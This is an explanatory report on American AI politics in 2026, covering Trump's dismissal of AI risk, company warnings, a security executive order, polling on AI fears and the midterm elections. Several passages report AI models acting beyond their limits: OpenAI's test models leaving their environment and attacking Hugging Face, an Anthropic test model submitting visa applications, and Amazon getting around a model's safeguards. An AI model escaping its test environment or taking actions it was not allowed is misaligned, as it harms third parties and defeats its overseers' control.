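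People with a stake in AI also warned about its risks. By the end of July, well over a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace the technology. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the statement in his newsletter under the heading "After the warning shots come the pleas".

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman agreed that slowing down would be worth it. He welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements and independent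 auditors, though he thought companies could start without waiting for a law.

Vance said that companies begging the government to regulate them felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had earlier accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules so complicated that younger competitors couldn't comply. Others suspected that the companies were advertising, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful.

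Trump said regulation would bankrupt the leading companies, while Vance suggested they wanted it as a hidden way to gain an advantage. Both claims can't be true of the same rules. But the companies were asking for particular kinds of regulation. In June, OpenAI had proposed that a federal center evaluate the most capable models without any power to block them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A company might well want such a rule even if it brought no competitive advantage, because it would reassure customers without stopping a release.

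The suspicion applies much less to Coxon, who had given up his job and accused his own employer of irresponsibility. It is also weak evidence about whether the warnings are true. In the earlier cases, the interested parties reassured the public, because Metropolitan Edison had an interest in calling its reactor safe and the cattle industry had an interest in selling beef. With AI, the public heard both warnings and reassurance from interested parties.

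### What the government did meanwhile

While Trump was calling AI risk a hoax, his administration was treating parts of it as real. In April, Anthropic showed a model called Mythos, whose skill at finding security flaws alarmed national security officials and bank regulators. White House staff drafted an order on testing such models. Trump pulled it at the last minute in May, but his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent revived it with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over opposition from Sacks.

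On June 2, Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" and sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Companies may then choose to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also says that this part of it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

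In practice the government went further later that week, when it put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, Anthropic's public version of Mythos, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on July 9 after talks about its safety. In September Trump said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, probably referring to the export controls.

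None of this prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The order and the talks with OpenAI concerned models about to be released, while the attack came from a test inside the company. OpenAI's models began leaving their test environment on the same day that OpenAI released Sol to the public. In June, the policy analyst Dave Kasten had called the order a reasonable compromise but asked what the government would learn about powerful models that companies used only internally.

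The government was also a large AI customer. In May, the Department of War announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026).

Congress had a serious bill to consider before the attack. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would require regular audits of the leading developers by licensed outside organizations. In return, it would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Transformer called it the best AI safety bill yet but expected it to fail, because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms and Republican leaders were skeptical too. As with offshore drilling in 2010, the obstacle was opposition from people who could block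 a law rather than a lack of drafts.

### Did Trump change his mind after September?

Trump's policy changed more than his language did. On September 29 he met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, and he and AI executives signed an accord that he called "morally binding". On October 4 he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. ABC News, in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), quoted him as saying that it would ensure that America "continues to lead the World" and would protect the interests of all Americans, but he didn't mention any danger to them. Five days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*, reported that he had called people "the enemy" if they still used that term.

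The task force took AI risk more seriously than its founder did. It held its first official meeting on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The advisers will examine cyberattacks, vital infrastructure, biological threats, technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last topic is close to what Trump had called a hoax a month before.

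The Super Intelligence Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents, and one of the leaders is building a system for AI companies to report breaches early. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Companies can ignore a morally binding accord without breaking the law.

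After the election, Trump said that the risks of AI were exaggerated and that people could control them, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*Трамп заявил, что риски ИИ преувеличены и их можно контролировать*, November 9, 2026). "Exaggerated" concedes slightly more than "hoax" did, because it implies that some risk exists, but it would be unwise to read much into one word translated into Russian and back. Both statements are public reassurances, and the later one is still categorical.

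### Cyberattacks by people using AI

Ordinary criminals use AI too. By early June, hackers had broken into well-known Instagram accounts with the help of an AI support assistant run by Meta, Instagram's owner, according to a 404 Media report that Transformer summarized. Trump's June order directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

AI can make such attacks faster. The models that attacked Hugging Face carried out tens of thousands of actions at high speed. Attackers may also turn to open models. Platformer points out that the makers of these models can't suspend a hacker's account or report him to the police, as the makers of closed models can.

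In these attacks, unlike the one on Hugging Face, people chose the targets. The attacks are a clear example of AI helping to do harm, but they are not evidence either way about whether AI will escape human control.

### Which harms could voters see?

The attack on Hugging Face was a visible harm, but a small one that was hard to picture. The public could easily hear about it and connect it with AI, because it made national news and OpenAI named its own models as the attackers. It is less clear that people understood it, since most have never used Hugging Face, no customer is reported to have lost money, and experts disagreed publicly about what had gone wrong.

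Coxon's resignation, though not itself a harm, seems to have moved more politicians in two days than the attack had in seven weeks. The attack may have helped him by unsettling Washington first, but his warning still had much of the political effect that theories of focusing events attribute to disasters.

AI's role in cyberattacks is harder to see. Victims of data theft usually can't tell whether the thieves used AI, so a voter could read about a dozen break-ins without connecting any of them with AI. The Instagram break-ins were easier to connect with AI because the hackers had used the company's own AI assistant.

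Rising power bills near data centers and fears about jobs were more familiar to most people than any of this. Axios described these concerns as the center of the backlash until September. But Trump's reassurances about extinction and takeover didn't address bills or jobs, so anger about an electricity bill is poor evidence that anyone felt misled by them.

### Which statements have events contradicted?

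| Statement | Relevant events | Standing in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump: no concern about extinction | None | Untested |
| Trump: "all other things bad" are a hoax | Instagram break-ins by early June, Hugging Face attack in July | False if taken literally |
| Trump: a strong president is the only guardrail needed | Both sets of attacks, and his own task force | Contradicted in part |
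| Trump: more good than bad | Too many to add up | Too vague to test |
| Amodei: a swarm could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | None yet | Untested |

The "hoax" post was wrong when he wrote it, since the attack on Hugging Face had been public for two months. A sympathetic reader would say he was referring only to catastrophes, and his supporters probably read it that way. That reading leaves an opponent little to use against him except the word "hoax".

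His claim that a strong president is enough of a guardrail fared worse. The attack on Hugging Face happened while he was president, and hackers can use open models that no American president controls. He then set up a task force, which would be unnecessary if a strong president were enough. He could reply that strong presidents set up task forces, but that would reduce his claim to saying that AI needs whatever guardrails he decides to build, which is much less reassuring.

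Nothing that happened in the autumn bears on the risk of extinction. Even if Hubinger is right about a 10 percent risk over ten years, and the risk is spread evenly, people had a 99.7 percent chance of surviving the three months after Trump's remark, so their survival is almost no evidence of which man is right. Reassuring people about extinction is also unusually safe for a politician, because no voters would be left to punish him if he were wrong. He runs more risk when he is equally confident about smaller harms, because voters would survive those and could hold him responsible.

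Amodei's forecast will be easier to judge, at least if it comes true. The twelve months in his essay end in September 2027. If no swarm has taken over the internet by then, his critics will call the forecast a false alarm. But he said only that a swarm might be capable of it, and only if companies and governments failed to build the necessary guardrails.

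## How has public opinion about AI responded to visible harms?

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In March, 55 percent had said the same, so the September figure is not evidence of a backlash. Because Americans were already worried about AI before July, a later poll can show an effect of the attack only if the same pollster had asked the same question earlier, and few had.

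### Harm in daily life

Both figures come from Quinnipiac University, which asked whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in "your day-to-day life." The share expecting more harm rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University's (2026) record of earlier answers. The September figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In both 2026 polls, 34 percent expected more good than harm.

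Interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults between March 19 and 23 for the March poll, which had a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to eMarketer's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026). If the September poll was about as precise, the change between the two has a margin of error of about 4.7 points (3.3 × √2), so the true change could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. The attack on Hugging Face therefore probably had a smaller effect on this question than the 4.5-point drop in support for nuclear energy after Fukushima. The attack did not cause the 11-point rise in the year before March 2026.

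The poll could still have missed an effect. The question is about daily life, and the attack may have alarmed people who still expected AI to be useful at work. The alarm may also have faded, as much of the alarm about Three Mile Island did in the months after the accident.

In the same September poll, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac reported no earlier answer to this question, so it is unclear how much the events of the summer changed this concern.

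An older British poll suggests the figure might have been high anyway. When YouGov surveyed 1,287 British adults before the attack, 75 percent were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Britons may worry more than Americans, but the two questions set a similarly low bar for concern, since someone who thinks the danger is remote can still be "somewhat concerned" about what AI could do one day.

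### Fear of extinction

YouGov has put a harsher question to Americans since 2023, asking how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth." The 2023 figures below come from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) and YouGov's repeat of it that November; the 2026 figure comes from YouGov (2026). The 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reports the same wording, probably from another YouGov survey.

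| Date | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

If the 2024 survey is comparable, concern fell by ten points and then rose by nine, all before the attack on Hugging Face. A change of that size after July would therefore not by itself show that the attack caused it.

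YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42 percent in 2023. Concern among conservatives barely changed over the same period, going from 45 to 44 percent.

Some of the 19-point rise in worry among liberals probably came after April. If liberals make up a quarter of adults, that rise would add almost five points to the national figure, but the national figure in April was about the same as in 2023. If liberals had already reached 61 percent by then, other people must have become less worried. This evidence is weak, because the April poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points, which could have hidden most of such a rise.

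Even if concern rose after April, the September warnings are a more likely cause than the attack. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a poll from September 18 to 21, less than two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and almost two months after OpenAI's admission. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed a week of warnings. People can evidently become more worried about a technology when insiders say it is dangerous, even if it has done no new harm.

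### Why polls on extinction disagree

Other pollsters have also asked Americans about extinction, with very different results. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between May 29 and June 3. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the research company Ipsos. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) covers a poll from mid-September.

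| Poll | What people said | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jain, May–June | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| ABC News, October | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| YouGov, March–April | They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Express Tribune, September | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About 67% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

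The figures are higher for weaker claims, and the dates matter much less. The highest and third-lowest figures both measure "concern," which is ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent might say she is very concerned because the outcome would be terrible, or not very concerned because it is unlikely. A politician who reads that 73 percent of voters fear for human survival should remember that less than half as many thought extinction was likely or a high risk.

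The ABC News poll also asked about hacking, a danger much closer to what had happened in July. Seventy-three percent, including majorities in every partisan and age group, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Fewer saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs (65 percent) or of people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62 percent). The attack may have put hacking at the top, but without an earlier poll we can't tell whether it was already there.

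### Misleading comparisons

Several polls that appear to show a change in opinion after the attack were conducted too early to measure one. In a Pew Research Center poll published on August 18, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. But Pew surveyed its 3,488 respondents in June, as Tangermann (2026) notes in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, so the result shows how people felt before the attack. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) repeated its spring survey of attitudes to AI between June 16 and July 19, finishing two days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible for the attack.

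In September, three-quarters of Americans told CNN's pollsters that the rapid growth of AI left them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI Anxiety* (2026). That is more than twenty points above the 52 percent Pew found three months earlier, but the gap may not reflect a change in opinion because the polls asked different questions. Pew lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited, and many do, while CNN asked about fear and hope as well as concern and excitement.

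An apparent fall in concern between two polls is also not evidence that the attack reassured anyone. In May, 71 percent said AI was moving too fast in a YouGov poll for *The Economist* (Tech Newsday, 2026, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*). In October, 64 percent told AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The two pollsters recruit people differently and may have offered them different answer choices, which could explain the seven-point gap.

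### Concern without salience

Before the attack, Americans who feared AI rarely treated it as a political priority. In Jain's poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only about 2 percent both thought this and put AI among their two most important issues. Among all voters, 6 percent put AI in their top two.

Some voters say extinction from AI is likely but don't treat it as a priority, even though it would make every other issue irrelevant. They may doubt that any politician can prevent it, or they may tell a pollster that it's likely without having thought about it much. A president who dismissed the risk in June would have contradicted more than a quarter of voters, but the risk was a priority for very few of them.

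The nonprofit Social Change Lab found something similar in a randomized trial in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. It tried to measure how willing each harm made people to act. On an index where the most motivating harm scored 100, environmental damage came first and human extinction last, with 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People usually get angry at someone specific, so a harm with a clear culprit may be more dangerous to a politician than a general fear of extinction, even if fewer people mention it to pollsters.

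Another way to measure how readily people think of AI is to ask them about extinction without mentioning AI. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on extinction risks, has asked people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware. In a later update, it put the share at 34 percent. This measures awareness better than a question that mentions AI, but it is a poor measure of salience because people rarely think about causes of extinction unless asked.

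An increase in salience after July would matter more for an election than a small increase in concern. Detecting that increase in salience would require repeating The Argument's question word for word.

### Trust in AI companies

Few Americans trusted the industry by the autumn. In September, 45 percent told Quinnipiac University that they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent did not have much, and only 3 percent had a lot. In March, 47 percent had told Quinnipiac that the people leading AI development did not represent their interests, up from 37 percent in April 2025, so trust was probably falling before the attack. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that Americans had also become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

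The reassurance penalty is smaller for a company that few people trust, because it has little trust to lose when a reassurance fails. British ministers were in the same position before the BSE announcement. But distrust of a company doesn't necessarily extend to a politician who defends it. The 74 percent who distrusted AI executives must have included many of Trump's voters, and they could still believe him while blaming Altman for the attack.

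### Support for rules

Support for regulating AI was already very high before July. In YouGov's spring poll, 48 percent wanted much more regulation, 27 percent wanted somewhat more, and 4 percent wanted less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 65 percent, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

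In September, 91 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac University that it was important for the United States to establish AI guardrails, and 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. These figures are higher than the spring ones, but the questions are easier to agree with. "Guardrails" can mean almost anything, including a strong president, as Trump used the word. When so many people already want rules, a harm can't add many supporters, but it can make existing ones care more, which yes-or-no questions don't measure.

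More people wanted to slow AI development than to stop it. Quinnipiac found that 47 percent wanted American companies to slow the development of powerful AI systems, and 30 percent wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

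People were much less sure who should write the rules. In a YouGov poll in the spring, 31 percent said they would support the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, 40 percent were opposed, and 30 percent didn't know. That last group had no existing view for a harm or a politician's reassurance to change.

### Party and age

By October, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. ABC News reports that 63 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of independents called AI bad for society, compared with 47 percent of Republicans. Forty percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 percent of Republicans. In YouGov's poll of September 18 to 21, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

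Much of the partisan gap in concern about AI predates Trump's dismissals. In YouGov's spring poll, 51 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans expected AI to have negative effects on society. In another survey from February and March, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, by 46 percent to 37, that some technology would end the human race (YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). The gaps in the autumn polls are wider, perhaps because Trump's remarks in September calmed Republicans, because the warnings alarmed mainly Democrats, or because the questions were worded differently.

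Fewer of Trump's supporters than other voters thought AI was dangerous, so they had less reason to feel that he had misled them. The same was true of Covid-19 in 2020. But nearly half of Republicans called AI bad for society, and most saw a high risk of it hacking secure systems. Reassurance about extinction was probably acceptable to them, but reassurance about cyberattacks would have contradicted what most of them believed.

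Age differences in opinion about AI depend heavily on the question. ABC News reports that 65 percent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 59 percent of people in their thirties and 53 percent of those 40 and older. In YouGov's spring poll, 44 percent of people under 30 expected negative effects on society, the same share as among those 65 and older. Young people may have become more negative about AI between the two polls, but YouGov also let people answer "neither positive nor negative," which 22 percent of the youngest group did, while almost everyone in the ABC News poll picked a side.

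People who dislike AI more don't necessarily want more rules for it. In YouGov's poll, 57 percent of people 65 and older wanted much more regulation, compared with 46 percent of those under 30. Older Americans are also more likely to vote, so a candidate would be unwise to treat anger about AI as a concern only of the young.

### Other countries, and a poll that shows concern falling

The Seismic Foundation, a group that studies how to interest the public in AI safety, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries for a 2025 report. It found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. In the same research, existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

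The fall from 67 to 36 percent seems to conflict with the other polls mostly because they cover different dates. YouGov also found that concern about extinction fell between 2023 and late 2024, then recovered by spring 2026, so both series could be right about the direction. But the fall is suspiciously large, about three times the size of YouGov's. A change that big often means that the pollster changed the question or the answer options, so relying on it would be risky without comparing the exact wording of both surveys.

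Extinction and loss of control are also different fears. A worker may worry that nobody can overrule an AI system that decides who gets a loan, but not believe that AI will kill everyone. In a June 2026 poll by the research firm Public First in wealthy and developing countries, loss of human control was one of the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse. Many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control" (GZERO Media, 2026). This poll also came before the attack.

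Comparing countries could better test the effect of Trump's words, because people around the world could read about the attack but only some had leaders who called the danger a hoax. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* provides a baseline from August 2025. Attitudes already differed between countries, but AI ranked low among the likely causes of human extinction in all of them. If YouGov repeated the survey, researchers could compare how much opinion had changed in each country, as Hohenemser and Renn did after Chernobyl. They would still have to allow for differences in how widely the press covered the attack.

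### Do extinction warnings crowd out other fears?

Some critics of the AI safety movement argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as spreading false information or making biased decisions. If they are right, September's warnings could have helped politicians by drawing attention away from job losses and electricity bills.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from its immediate harms, in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about each kind of risk. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People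 were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

The experiments are stronger evidence than any of the polls that warnings raise concern, since random assignment rules out most other explanations. The American polls are consistent with the experiments. In October, after a month of news about extinction, 65 percent of Americans still saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. But participants in the experiments read a few headlines and answered questions straight away, so the results can't show whether months of coverage would eventually push other worries aside. They also provide little evidence about reassurance, because reading that AI will bring benefits is different from hearing a president say that it won't do harm.

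### Measuring the effect of the attack itself

None of these figures measures how many people had heard of the attack on Hugging Face, understood it or blamed AI for it, or how many had heard Trump call AI risk a hoax. Without that information, even a clear rise in concern would leave several steps between a visible harm and political punishment untested.

A survey under way in July may offer a better way to measure the attack's effect. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) surveyed 5,154 adults between July 5 and August 1. The researchers could compare answers given before and after OpenAI's admission on July 21, much as Jan Goebel and colleagues did with interviews before and after Fukushima. They would need to check that early and late respondents were similar, because the survey filled quotas from online volunteers. They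 would also have to end the "before" group by July 16, when Hugging Face announced the break-in.

The same survey couldn't show whether Trump's reassurance lowered trust in him after the attack, because it ended more than a month before his remarks. To test this, pollsters could remind half of their respondents of the "hoax" post and compare their opinion of him with that of the other half. This would work better than asking people whether they remembered his remarks and trusted him less because of them, since people are poor judges of their own reasons.

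## Did dismissing AI risk cost candidates votes in November 2026?

There is very little evidence that candidates lost votes in November 2026 for dismissing the dangers of AI itself, although the backlash against data centers was large. Voters sided against data centers in nearly every local contest about them. Republicans also lost both houses of Congress seven weeks after President Trump called AI risk a hoax, and many commentators concluded that AI had contributed to the defeat.

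### The results

By November 6, Democrats had won 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House, up from 47 and 215 after the 2024 election. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) calls it their biggest congressional landslide in half a century. They even won in Kansas, which had last elected a Democratic senator in 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

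Democrats also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. All three winners had taken a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott. She had promised a moratorium on new data centers until the legislature deals with their effects on water, electricity, air and property rights, according to Curi's *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (2026). Texas accounts for 41 percent of the new American data center capacity expected in 2028, so even a short halt there would be expensive for the industry.

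Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, almost half of them in Ohio, and the side opposing data centers won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have allowed or helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required extra review of data centers and other developments. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, limited large data centers that ask for tax breaks, according to a Semafor report that Merchant (2026) quotes in *A generative election*.

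These places weren't a random sample of the country, because some of the measures responded to a specific project nearby. But opinion elsewhere was similar. In August, researchers at the University of Massachusetts surveyed 1,000 adults and found that 65 percent opposed having a data center in their community, as did 52 percent of Republicans (Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026).

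Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. The measures are therefore strong evidence of a backlash against data centers, but they show almost nothing about whether voters punished politicians.

### What the advertisements attacked

Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about data centers during the general election, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact reported in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). Democrats spent $140 million, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million. More than half of the total went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million and Republicans spent nothing.

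Almost all of these advertisements were negative. When Otterbein and Thompson asked AdImpact for one that openly supported data centers, the firm couldn't identify any. Republicans attacked data centers too, as NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reported in September, and by then the subject was also common in local races. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) found that more than 700 candidates had run digital advertisements about data centers. In many races, both candidates claimed to oppose data centers, so the issue was less likely to move votes between parties.

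The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about technology companies or AI (*The AI Election*, 2026). These advertisements cost about $60 million. The group found only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Most of the new ones linked technology companies or data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, and fewer warned of AI's dangers.

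Tech Oversight argues that so many campaigns wouldn't have paid for the message unless their own polling showed that it worked. The spending is reasonable evidence that the message tested well at some point, but campaigns also copy one another. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that just before the election, operatives in both parties told the *New York Post* that attacks on data centers were performing poorly.

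One Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, attacked Republicans over AI law instead of data centers. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Tomorrow Together announced a $4 million campaign against four House Republicans who had voted for the bill: Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett of Michigan. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reports that polls in the four districts found voters more concerned about blocking state AI laws than about data centers. The polling firm was working for Tomorrow Together, which is a reason for some caution about the finding.

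The group also spent $2.5 million against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). It couldn't use the same attack on them, because both had voted with 97 other senators to remove the ban.

All six Republicans lost. Even if the House advertisements caused some of those defeats, voters punished those candidates for their vote on the bill, not for reassuring them about AI. A congressman can support preemption because he thinks fifty different sets of rules are unworkable, without saying that AI is safe. The bill also cut taxes and health spending, so voters had plenty of other reasons to resent it.

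### Would the six have lost anyway?

All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, but this is weaker evidence of the group's influence than it seems. The four House members among them had each won by less than four points in 2024, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats nationwide in 2026. If each target had an 80 percent chance of losing without the group's involvement, and the races were independent, all six would lose about one time in four (0.8⁶ = 0.26). The true chance is probably higher, because candidates of the same party tend to lose together.

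The advertisements also came late. Curi reported the House campaign on October 29, five days before the election, when many people had already voted. Marshall's defeat is harder to attribute to other causes, since his state normally elects Republicans easily. But Democrats also won Senate races in Texas and South Carolina, and a group with limited money would naturally spend it on races that already looked close.

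A similar group, Guardrails Alliance, which draws on AI industry employees and teachers' unions, opposed five candidates in the general election, and all of them lost. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the two groups' combined record as "11 for 11", but Husted is on both lists, so only ten people lost. One of them was a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles. His defeat is the most interesting of the ten because a national swing to Democrats can't explain it, but it is a single race in a city where Democrats often run against each other for local reasons.

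### The record of the AI industry's money

AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the whole election cycle, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks with opposite aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm.

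In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most, about $4.8 million, on supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that the network spent most of its other general election money on safe seats. Andrews might have won anyway in such a good year for Democrats, but the money gave her an easy line of attack. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

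The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores had been polling in single digits before the industry's attacks made him famous. He lost to Micah Lasher, whose views were similar. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out that Lasher had also sponsored the law and that he supported a moratorium on data centers.

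Public First backed candidates of both parties, which helps to roughly separate a candidate's party from the position of the group that paid for the ads. The table covers the competitive or otherwise notable general election races that Gage names, and leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Who backed the candidate | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
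| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

A prediction that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right 12 times out of 13, compared with only eight for a prediction that everyone with safety money would win and everyone with industry money would lose. In one Florida district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat with industry backing, beat Scott Singer, a Republican with safety backing.

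Thirteen races are too few to rule out a modest effect of AI policy, and a backer's views are only a rough guide to a candidate's own. But voters evidently did not reward Republicans for having the support of people who worry about AI. Gage, whose Higher Ground Institute comes from progressive campaign technology, also warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

### How 56 percent and 1 percent can both be right

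In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their choice. A week later, Brent Buchanan described a finding by the Republican firm Cygnal that 1 percent named AI as what drove their vote. The two polls don't contradict each other, though each side of the argument quotes the figure it prefers.

The exit poll let voters call any number of issues important, while Cygnal's respondents apparently had to pick one. If ten voters all said prices were a crucial factor and six of them also called data centers a major factor, data centers would score 60 percent on the first type of question. If the same voters, with the same views, were then asked what mattered most, nine might say prices and one the war with Iran, and data centers would score zero.

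Other polls fit this explanation. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that 56 percent of voters cited AI and data centers, but larger shares cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. When NBC's October poll asked for the most important issue facing the country, only 3 percent chose AI data centers. The subjects also differed slightly. Cygnal's figure is for AI, while the exit poll asked about AI and data centers together, and far more people have an opinion about a nearby data center than about AI policy.

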